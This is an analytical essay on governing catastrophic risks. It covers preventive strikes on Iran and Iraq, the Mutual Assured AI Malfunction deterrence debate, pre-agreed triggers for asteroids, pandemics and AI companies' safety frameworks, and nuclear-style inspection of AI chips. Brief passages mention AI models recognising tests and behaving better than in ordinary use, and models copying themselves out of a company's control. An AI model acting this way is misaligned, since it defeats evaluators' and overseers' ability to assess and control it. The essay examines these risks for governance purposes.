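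Iran has argued that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes. Both strikes followed critical findings by the IAEA. Other governments may conclude that cooperating with inspectors won't protect them, or could even help an attacker.

The war has also caused many civilian casualties, with Iran already reporting 1,444 by mid-March. The strikes have clearly reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, at least for now. But they may also have made Iran want a bomb more, and nobody outside the country can confirm where its most dangerous material is, so it is too early to say that the strikes made an Iranian bomb less likely.

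### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may become powerful enough to dominate every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and large AI projects are hard to protect. Since each state knows this, none should dare to bid openly for dominance. They call this situation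 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that helped to deter nuclear war.

MAIM is mainly a claim about deterrence. If it works as intended, the threat of sabotage is enough and no one carries it out. Hendrycks and colleagues believe it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers, but they want states to make it more stable by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what those data centres do.

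The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A nuclear attacker expects devastating retaliation, whereas a state whose AI project is sabotaged may lose little more than the project. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state and that sabotage would cost it 20. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the attempt is worth

100(1 − *s*) − 20*s*

This is positive unless *s* is above about 83%, so rivals would need to be very likely to succeed. If the punishment were a nuclear strike that reduced the state's payoff by 10,000, a 1% chance of it would be enough.

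A RAND analysis by Iskander Rehman and colleagues argues that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing an AI project, because the state would lose about as much by giving up the project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats would still be useful. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose a less alarming way to develop AI. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

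#### Seeing what a rival is doing

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't follow each other's progress well enough for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress could also come too quickly for spies to report it, or be spread across many laboratories.

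Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China buying large numbers of chips, assume that China was close to superintelligence, and sabotage an ordinary cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. If each side fears that the other will sabotage it by mistake, both have a reason to strike early, as in Schelling's example.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They want inspections and other checks to reduce it. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but their comparison of MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme suggests a difficulty. The attacks on Iran led it to shut out inspectors. If a state responded to AI sabotage by hiding its next project, its rivals would lose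 the information that MAIM depends on.

#### Where the red line lies

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps. A state could move gradually towards superintelligence without taking any step that seemed to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement without human researchers. They also argue that a line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals appear reluctant to test the threshold.

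Vagueness may work when the forbidden act is rare and obviously hostile, but AI research is a normal commercial activity, and there may be no particular day when people stop contributing to it. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, and suggest that better monitoring would allow states to agree on an earlier line if that estimate proves wrong.

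#### Escalation

Sabotage could also start a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore risk American dominance rather than attempt sabotage, and American leaders who expect this might not believe a Chinese threat to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would act in graduated steps and explain in advance what would lead to a stronger response. They also reject the description of such threats as coercive and unilateral, because they consider a bid for total dominance the real aggression and expect international norms to change accordingly. Current law gives their position little support. If the ability to build a nuclear bomb is not an armed attack, training a powerful AI model hardly seems to be one.

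Their most persuasive claim is the more modest one that fear of sabotage could push states towards inspections and enforceable agreements. MAIM would then be a reason to negotiate, and its success would depend on the agreement that followed. As a permanent arrangement, it looks much less stable than nuclear deterrence, because states would have to keep making uncertain judgements about their rivals, like the one that went wrong in Iraq.

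### Making attackers and objectors answer for their claims

Some people who opposed the Iraq war still wanted to keep preventive force available. In *Preventive War a Useful Tool*, Steinberg (2005) argued against unilateral wars to overthrow governments, but thought force might be needed to stop weapons proliferation, genocide or the spread of a deadly disease. Steinberg wanted to make preventive force more limited and more legitimate.

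In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a way to hold states accountable for preventive attacks. A state that wanted to strike first would make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body review its claims and its use of force afterwards. If the body found the claims false or the force excessive, the state would face sanctions. States that had opposed the attack would also have to answer for what they had said, and could face sanctions if they proved wrong. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar checks.

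The scheme is attractive because it discourages both exaggerated alarms and careless vetoes. Had it been in place before the Iraq war, American officials would have known that a review would compare their claims with whatever weapons the army found. They might have examined the intelligence more carefully or given inspectors more time.

Lee's main objection, in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), is the moral one that a state does not make itself liable to attack merely because others expect it to be aggressive later. Lee compares prevention to punishing someone for a crime they have not begun to commit, which would be unjust even after a fair trial. Buchanan and Keohane start from the human rights of everyone involved, not only the rights of states, so they count the people an attack might save as well as those it would kill. This makes their position somewhat persuasive when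 the danger is global, although the people attacked may be no more responsible for the danger than anyone else.

Lee also doubts that good procedures can replace a clear rule. "Don't strike first" is easy to apply, but a rule that allows some first strikes depends on controversial judgements that are open to bias, and requiring permission reduces that bias without removing it.

After the invasion of Iraq, reviewers could discover whether it had chemical weapons, but not whether it would have used them. Luban says that once a preventive war has begun, nobody will ever know whether the fear behind it was correct. Low-probability accidents pose the same problem. If a state destroyed a laboratory that had a 1% chance of starting a pandemic, the absence of a pandemic would not show whether the attack had prevented one, and reviewers could judge only whether 1% had been a reasonable estimate. A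 large enough catastrophe might also leave nobody able to penalize those who had wrongly blocked an attack.

It is also hard to see who would punish a great power. In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane themselves observe that permanent members of the Security Council face few serious consequences for misusing their vetoes, and that no court can review the Council's decisions. A public hearing would also warn the target, which could then hide its project or finish it quickly.

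Buchanan and Keohane's later paper deals with humanitarian crises and attacks on fragile democracies. In it, they have become sceptical about letting a coalition of democracies authorise force. They are more sympathetic to an arrangement in which a state chooses in advance which other states may intervene on its territory, and in what circumstances. This solves much of the problem of consent when a government wants protection from a coup. A government that is building a dangerous technology is much less likely to invite others to destroy that technology, though it might agree to limits and inspections if its rivals accepted the same ones.

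## Thresholds agreed in advance, from asteroids to AI

States that cannot agree on what to do in an emergency may find it easier to agree beforehand on what counts as one. A *trigger* is a threshold, fixed in advance, that starts a specified response when crossed. It needs a measurable quantity, a threshold value, someone to declare that the threshold has been crossed, and a required response. Existing triggers often lack at least one of these.

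| | Asteroids | Disease outbreaks | OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Chance of hitting the Earth | Danger to other countries, with no single measure | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Threshold | 1% | An "extraordinary event" that may need an international response | "Critical" ability |
| Who declares it | A network of astronomers | The head of the World Health Organization | The company |
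| Response | Notify all UN members and consider space missions | Non-binding advice to governments | Stronger safeguards during development |

### What a trigger gains and costs

The main advantage of agreeing on thresholds in advance is that nobody has to bargain over whether to respond while the danger grows. Agreement is also easier before anyone knows who will be in danger. Any country could lie in the path of the next asteroid, so each has a reason to support a rule requiring capable states to help. Once astronomers work out where the asteroid might land, the countries that are safe have much less reason to support it.

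A trigger also gives states a definite line, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players lacked when cooperation collapsed. But unlike crossing a natural threshold, crossing an agreed line doesn't itself cause a catastrophe, so a state can still gain by ignoring the line unless others punish it for doing so.

The right threshold depends on the response. If a response costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above *C*/*L*. Sending a warning costs almost nothing, so even a small chance justifies it. A $1 billion space mission to prevent $50 billion of damage is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2%, or higher still if the mission might make things worse. It therefore makes sense to set several thresholds, with the cheapest responses triggered first.

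A low threshold produces many false alarms. If astronomers' estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

The quantity people can measure may also be a poor guide to the danger. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a proposed treaty requiring strict oversight of any AI model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power. Inspectors could estimate the computing power used fairly easily, but a developer with better algorithms might build an equally dangerous model with less. And whoever controls a threshold may be tempted to move it just as it starts to matter.

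### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid impacts have the clearest trigger for action of any catastrophic risk. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a collaboration of observatories and astronomers, alerts governments when an asteroid has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up of space agencies, considers possible missions when the chance is above 1%, the impact could come within 50 years and the asteroid is more than 50 metres across.

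On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had passed close to the Earth two days earlier. By 29 January its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 was 1.3%. According to Kofler's *Near Earth Asteroids*, three centres checked the calculation, and the UN's space office then notified every member state, the first time an asteroid had met the criteria for notification. Astronomers first estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across and later settled on about 60. An asteroid of that size could destroy a city and cause severe damage up to 80 km away, but it would not threaten civilisation, so the case tested the warning system on a much smaller danger than a global catastrophe.

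The estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1% in February, then fell to 0.004% on the 24th. This pattern is normal, because a rise may mean only that better observations have narrowed the asteroid's possible positions. Suppose that the asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, covers 1.3% of that line. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the line is short enough to lie entirely to one side of the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero.

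The mission-planning group met in late January and early February and decided it was too early to plan a specific mission. Waiting was sensible while new observations were arriving almost daily, but the asteroid was due to fade from view in April and would not return until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3% in April, governments would have had to either build a spacecraft for a threat that would probably disappear or wait until 2028 and lose half the available time.

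Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* describes how difficult the second choice would have been. In 2022 the American spacecraft DART changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing into it. Simulations suggested that one similar spacecraft could deflect a 90-metre asteroid, but the small change in its course would take ten years to add up to a miss, and fewer than eight years remained. Experts considered redirecting several spacecraft already in flight to inspect 2024 YR4, but none could reach it.

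After astronomers had ruled out an impact with Earth, the asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Observations in February 2026 ruled that out too, as the International Asteroid Warning Network announced on 5 March.

The alarm worked as intended, and countries on poor terms shared data and discussed what to do. But the agreed response went little further. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin call it "the activation of a plan to make a plan" in *Enabling planetary defense*.

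### Who may move an asteroid?

Members of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group found it much easier to agree on thresholds than on what to do once a threshold was crossed. The group finished its report on thresholds in October 2018. Seven years later, its work on where to aim a deflected asteroid was unfinished, and it was still collecting literature for its study of nuclear devices (Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, 2025).

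Nobody has clear authority to order a deflection. The group has 20 members, decides by consensus and can only give advice. In *Planetary Defence Decision Tree*, Byers, Boley and Hook (2023) expect the UN Security Council to become involved in any real crisis. The Council could issue orders binding every country, and it can move quickly, as it did the day after the attacks of September 2001. But any permanent member could veto a resolution, and 178 of the UN's 193 members would have no vote. The General Assembly includes every member, but its resolutions aren't binding.

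No country has a clear duty to act either. The possible impact sites for 2024 YR4 stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and included Lagos and Mumbai. None were in the United States, the country best equipped to stop the asteroid. Scientific American reports that some experts wondered whether the American government would have helped freely, demanded something in return or done nothing.

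A deflection can also put new people in danger. It moves the point of impact along a line across the Earth's surface until the asteroid misses the planet, and a mission that falls short leaves the impact point somewhere on that line. Byers and colleagues discuss a 2023 exercise in which the shortest way off the Earth was eastward, over several African countries that the asteroid would otherwise have missed. Moving the impact point westward would have taken more than twice the deflection, but its path would have crossed the Atlantic, the south-central United States and north-western Mexico, where fewer people live.

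Suppose an asteroid will kill 100,000 people in one country. A mission has a 95% chance of making it miss Earth and a 5% chance of diverting it to a second country, where it would kill 500,000. The mission reduces expected deaths from 100,000 to 25,000, but all the remaining danger falls on people who were safe before. Byers and colleagues argue that imposing a deadly risk on a country without its consent would normally be illegal, however many lives it saved elsewhere. They also raise the possibility of a threatened country attacking the launch site.

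The law on compensation may discourage states from helping. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. It is unclear whether this covers damage from an asteroid that a spacecraft has pushed. Kendal and colleagues point out that a state has no obligation to launch a mission, but could face enormous claims if it launches one that goes wrong. They suggest treating a mission that many states have approved as a joint launch, so that they all share the liability, though they accept that current law probably doesn't allow this.

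Nuclear devices are the most disputed option. They may be the only method powerful enough to deflect an asteroid that is large or found late. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in outer space, and it binds the United States, Russia and Britain. China and France never joined it. Kendal and colleagues see some room to argue that the ban does not cover explosions far from the Earth, because these would not put radioactive material into the human environment, which the treaty was meant to prevent. This reading seems strained, since the treaty explicitly bans nuclear explosions in space. The Security Council could authorise an exception, or a state might plead necessity afterwards. Byers and colleagues doubt that a state facing destruction would care much about the law.

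Even carrying a nuclear device on a scouting mission as a backup could alarm other governments, who might assume that someone had already decided to use it. A sound agreement would also have to allow for leaving the asteroid alone, because if it is small and heading for a remote area, evacuating people may be safer than trying to move it.

### Sagan and Ostro's deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that a state able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so an attacker would have many to choose from. Sagan and Ostro feared that a permanent deflection system could be more dangerous than the asteroids, and favoured searching for threats before building such a system.

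Their argument depends on how rare large impacts are. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a globally catastrophic asteroid impact happens about once every several hundred thousand years. At one every 500,000 years, the chance in any century is about 0.02%. A system that prevented every such impact would still do more harm than good if its chance of causing one, through malice or error, were more than 0.02% per century. Nobody could demonstrate that a government-run system was that safe.

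Kendal and colleagues reply that practical constraints have mostly discredited the fear that asteroids could be used as weapons. An attacker would need a suitable asteroid and years of work, and other countries' astronomers could see the asteroid change course. A state with the necessary rockets could instead build missiles that would arrive within an hour. An accident seems more plausible. A mission could push an asteroid through a "keyhole", a small region of space where the Earth's gravity would put it on course to hit the planet on a later orbit.

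States could partly avoid the dilemma by agreeing on a trigger, so that they would build a deflection system only after astronomers had found a real threat. But the asteroid 2024 YR4 would have left less than eight years to design, build and launch one. States could reduce the delay by preparing scouting spacecraft in advance. These would be much less useful to an attacker than a stock of nuclear devices.

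### The WHO's declaration on COVID-19

The WHO's trigger has no numerical threshold. Its director-general can declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, defined as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general makes the final decision after taking advice from a committee of experts.

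The committee first met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration and objected that the rules allowed only a full emergency or none. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed the committee and waited. The committee met again on 30 January and supported a declaration, which Tedros made that day. In the week between the meetings, the WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818, partly because China was testing more people.

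An independent panel reviewing the response in 2021 concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It was more critical of what came next, and described February 2020 as a lost month in which many governments waited to see what would happen. A declaration a week earlier might have achieved little, because it would not have required governments to act, and they were free to ignore the WHO's advice.

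The split also shows the value of letting one person make the final decision. In July 2022 the committee on mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, leaned nine to six against declaring an emergency, but Tedros declared one. This arrangement prevents a divided committee from blocking an alarm, but it makes the alarm depend heavily on one official's judgement.

Governments changed the rules in June 2024, with effect from September 2025. They created a higher level called a *pandemic emergency*, for a disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. Including high risk lets the WHO act before the worst has happened. The changes also strengthened the WHO's role in helping countries obtain vaccines and treatments.

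But the committee members who hesitated in January 2020 wanted something short of a full emergency, and the new level is above a full emergency. Negotiators discussed an intermediate alert but left it out. The WHO's recommendations still do not bind governments, and the United States rejected all the changes.

### Tail risk treaties

Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring *tail risk treaties*, particularly for environmental dangers, under which states would rapidly increase their efforts when early signs of a catastrophe appeared. For example, states might agree to modest limits on emissions now and much deeper cuts if scientists detected that a major ice sheet was becoming unstable.

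A government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing such a treaty, since it expects never to have to make the deeper cuts, while one that fears the danger gets a promise of action if its fears prove correct. They can therefore agree on a response without first agreeing on the probability, which helps when experts' estimates differ as widely as they do for AI.

The approach works only if the warning comes early enough. An ice sheet may already be past saving when its instability becomes obvious, and countries need decades to replace their power stations. States would also have a strong incentive to dispute the evidence once acting on it would cost them money. A treaty could reduce that problem by naming the measurements and the scientists in advance, but it would still need a way to penalise a government that refused to act.

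The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed something similar for AI in TIME. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty builds on "if-then commitments", which take effect if developers find that a model has specified dangerous abilities. Leading AI companies have made such commitments on their own since 2023.

### What AI companies have promised

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached certain thresholds, a promise it has since dropped. For example, if a model became able to significantly help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to add stronger protections against misuse and theft before continuing. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* three months later.

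OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now uses two thresholds. A model's ability is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The company promises not to release a model with High ability without adequate safeguards. A model with Critical ability needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to use, and the company's leadership decides.

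On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, one reason for its training slowdown that month. For cyberattacks, Critical ability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. It concluded on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and released it two days later with stronger protections.

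The trigger changed what OpenAI did. The company acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, the opposite of what the WHO's committee did in January 2020. But OpenAI itself had written the threshold, tested the model and judged whether its safeguards were good enough, while it had a valuable product waiting to be released. Its response was also partly improvised. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had noted that the company had not yet worked out what to do about Critical abilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

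### How the thresholds have moved

OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now release high-risk models with suitable precautions, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the framework and left that risk to its rules for users.

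Anthropic publishes a record of its own revisions, which include the following.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Reaching the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently would now lead to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards. Full assessments could be six months apart instead of three. |
| March 2025 | It added new thresholds, and dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. |
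| May 2025 | Its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. |
| February 2026 | It stopped promising to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what competitors did. |
| July 2026 | It redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research. |

Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are persuasive. A company that learns a test is useless should replace it. But several of the changes reduced what Anthropic had to do, and the one in May 2025 came in the same month that it first applied that security standard to a model. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a threshold or changed it to avoid its requirements. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers believe the February 2026 rewrite broke the company's commitments.

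The July change shows how hard it is to define a threshold precisely. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the overall rate of progress. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a third of its former rate without AI, and that AI tripled it. The overall rate would be unchanged, so the test would not be met even though AI was responsible for most of the progress. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue steadily without speeding up. That may be right, but a company could become heavily dependent on AI researchers without meeting this test. A separate test covers models that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost.

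### Why there is no shared threshold

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could show the evidence to governments and competitors and persuade them to require the same safeguards. Anthropic (2026) admits that this mostly did not happen, because the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish.

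Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution despite this uncertainty because it needed nobody else's agreement. Persuading a competitor to add the same safeguards requires much better evidence. Astronomers can check each other's calculations of an asteroid's orbit within days, but there is no comparable method for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

Companies also have reasons to avoid a common rule. Mengesha argues that vague commitments leave them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors, and that a precise trigger takes away managers' discretion. A formal agreement between American companies could also break antitrust law.

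Separate thresholds are even weaker if they include exceptions that let companies follow a competitor, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five companies each have a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough to release, and that all of them allow such exceptions. The chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%, and the others may then release theirs.

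In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It has since proposed that all leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor their models, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

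To measure progress, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Companies could measure this much more easily than a model's ability to make a weapon. But later training can make a model far better at cyberattacks without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity alone could miss the abilities that worried OpenAI about Astra.

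Mengesha proposes a way for companies to coordinate before they agree on a threshold. A public authority would write a set of emergency scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

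This would at least let each company know what the others intended to do, and let the authority discover before an emergency if two plans each relied on the other party to act first. But the bond would have to be large. A company that expected to earn $10 billion from a model would hardly stop to save a $100 million deposit. The authority could also collect the money only if it found out that the trigger had been met.

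## International inspection and the argument for a central authority

A penalty for ignoring a trigger is useful only if someone can discover that a state or company has crossed it. Agreements therefore need verification, which means ways of checking that others keep them. Governments often resist verification because inspectors have to see things that states and companies would rather keep secret. They resist even more when the inspecting body could also order them to stop an activity.

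### From sharing information to giving orders

| Mechanism | What participants give up | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared information | Some secrecy | Accidents and dangers that someone reports | Anything a participant hides or fails to notice |
| Common standards | Freedom to choose their own tests | Whether a tested product meets the standard | Dangers that the tests don't cover |
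| Licensing | Freedom to start without permission | Weaknesses in an applicant's plans | Projects that never apply |
| Inspection | Control over who enters their sites | False statements about the sites that inspectors visit | Secret sites, and what a government intends to do later |
| Power to stop or punish | The final decision | Nothing by itself | Whatever the other mechanisms miss |

A UN scientific panel already shares information about AI. In July 2026 it presented a preliminary report in which it warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Such a panel can alert governments to dangers they have overlooked, but it depends on evidence that others choose to provide.

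Common standards matter because two laboratories can each call their work safe after checking different things. Even a common test is weak evidence of safety if an AI model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Under a licensing system, developers who apply for a licence have to show that a project is safe before starting it, but the system does not put this burden on developers who never apply.

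Most countries still have much to do even on domestic oversight. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, assessed 24 countries and found that most had suitable institutions but were weaker at verification and at holding developers to account. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements, but those would do little to reassure other countries.

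### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government asked a committee how the world might control them. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which came out in March, concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium mines and processing plants could supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The report proposed that an international authority own or run the dangerous facilities everywhere. A state that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

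Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN, presented a revised version on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state should be able to veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, then agree on controls.

Much of the disagreement was about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building any. The Soviet government also expected other states to outvote it, so it refused to give up its veto. On 30 December 1946, ten of the twelve members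 of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A better offer might not have succeeded either, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. But a similar quarrel could easily stop an agreement on AI. Amodei's plan to widen the American lead before negotiating limits would require China to trust that the limits would follow.

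### What nuclear inspectors achieved and missed

Later agreements transferred much less authority. The IAEA, which governments set up in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 can keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

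Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work much like auditors. Each government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. The inspectors compare these declarations with plant records, measure samples of the material, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it between visits. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency estimates that amount as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

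Checking that no plutonium is missing is fairly easy in a store of sealed containers but much harder in a large plant. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. A 1% measurement error there would amount to 80 kg a year, enough for ten bombs.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partly responsible, because American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. But inspections made it easier for states to believe that their neighbours were keeping their promise not to build nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and inspectors who examined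 its records found no sign that it had hidden any nuclear material.

In other cases the inspectors did not know where to look. Before 1991 they visited only the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret enrichment programme, although some of the work took place at a research centre they regularly inspected. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear material, but each state can choose whether to accept it. An Iranian exile group, not the agency, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Syria was very probably building a secret reactor until Israel bombed it in 2007.

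The inspectors did their job in North Korea. Their samples showed in 1992 that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted, and the agency reported this to the Security Council the following year. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which requires only three months' notice to withdraw, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Years of sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they could build bombs without breaking it.

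Inspections helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. The world has survived these failures partly because each added one more nuclear-armed state that other states could still deter. The same record would be much less reassuring if one undetected project could start a pandemic or release an AI system that nobody could control.

### Could inspectors do the same for AI?

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) also draws on earlier efforts against nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the organisation that inspects for chemical weapons.

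The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for computing hardware. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Similarly, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check that the snapshots matched. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

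Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips. Suppose that there are a million chips on the register and a forbidden training run uses 10,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching the run (1 − 0.99^300). But if the run uses only unregistered chips, inspectors can't catch it this way, however many registered chips they examine.

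Keeping a complete register would be difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to provide restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he was unaware of chips reaching China through Megaspeed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An international agency could lose track of chips if even their manufacturer can.

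Counting chips also misses much of the danger. Adapting an existing model usually takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and the adapted model may have dangerous abilities that the original lacked. Unlike plutonium, a finished model can be copied without limit by anyone who steals or downloads it. Plutonium in an undeclared laboratory is also strong evidence of a weapons programme, while undeclared chips could have an ordinary use, such as running a video service.

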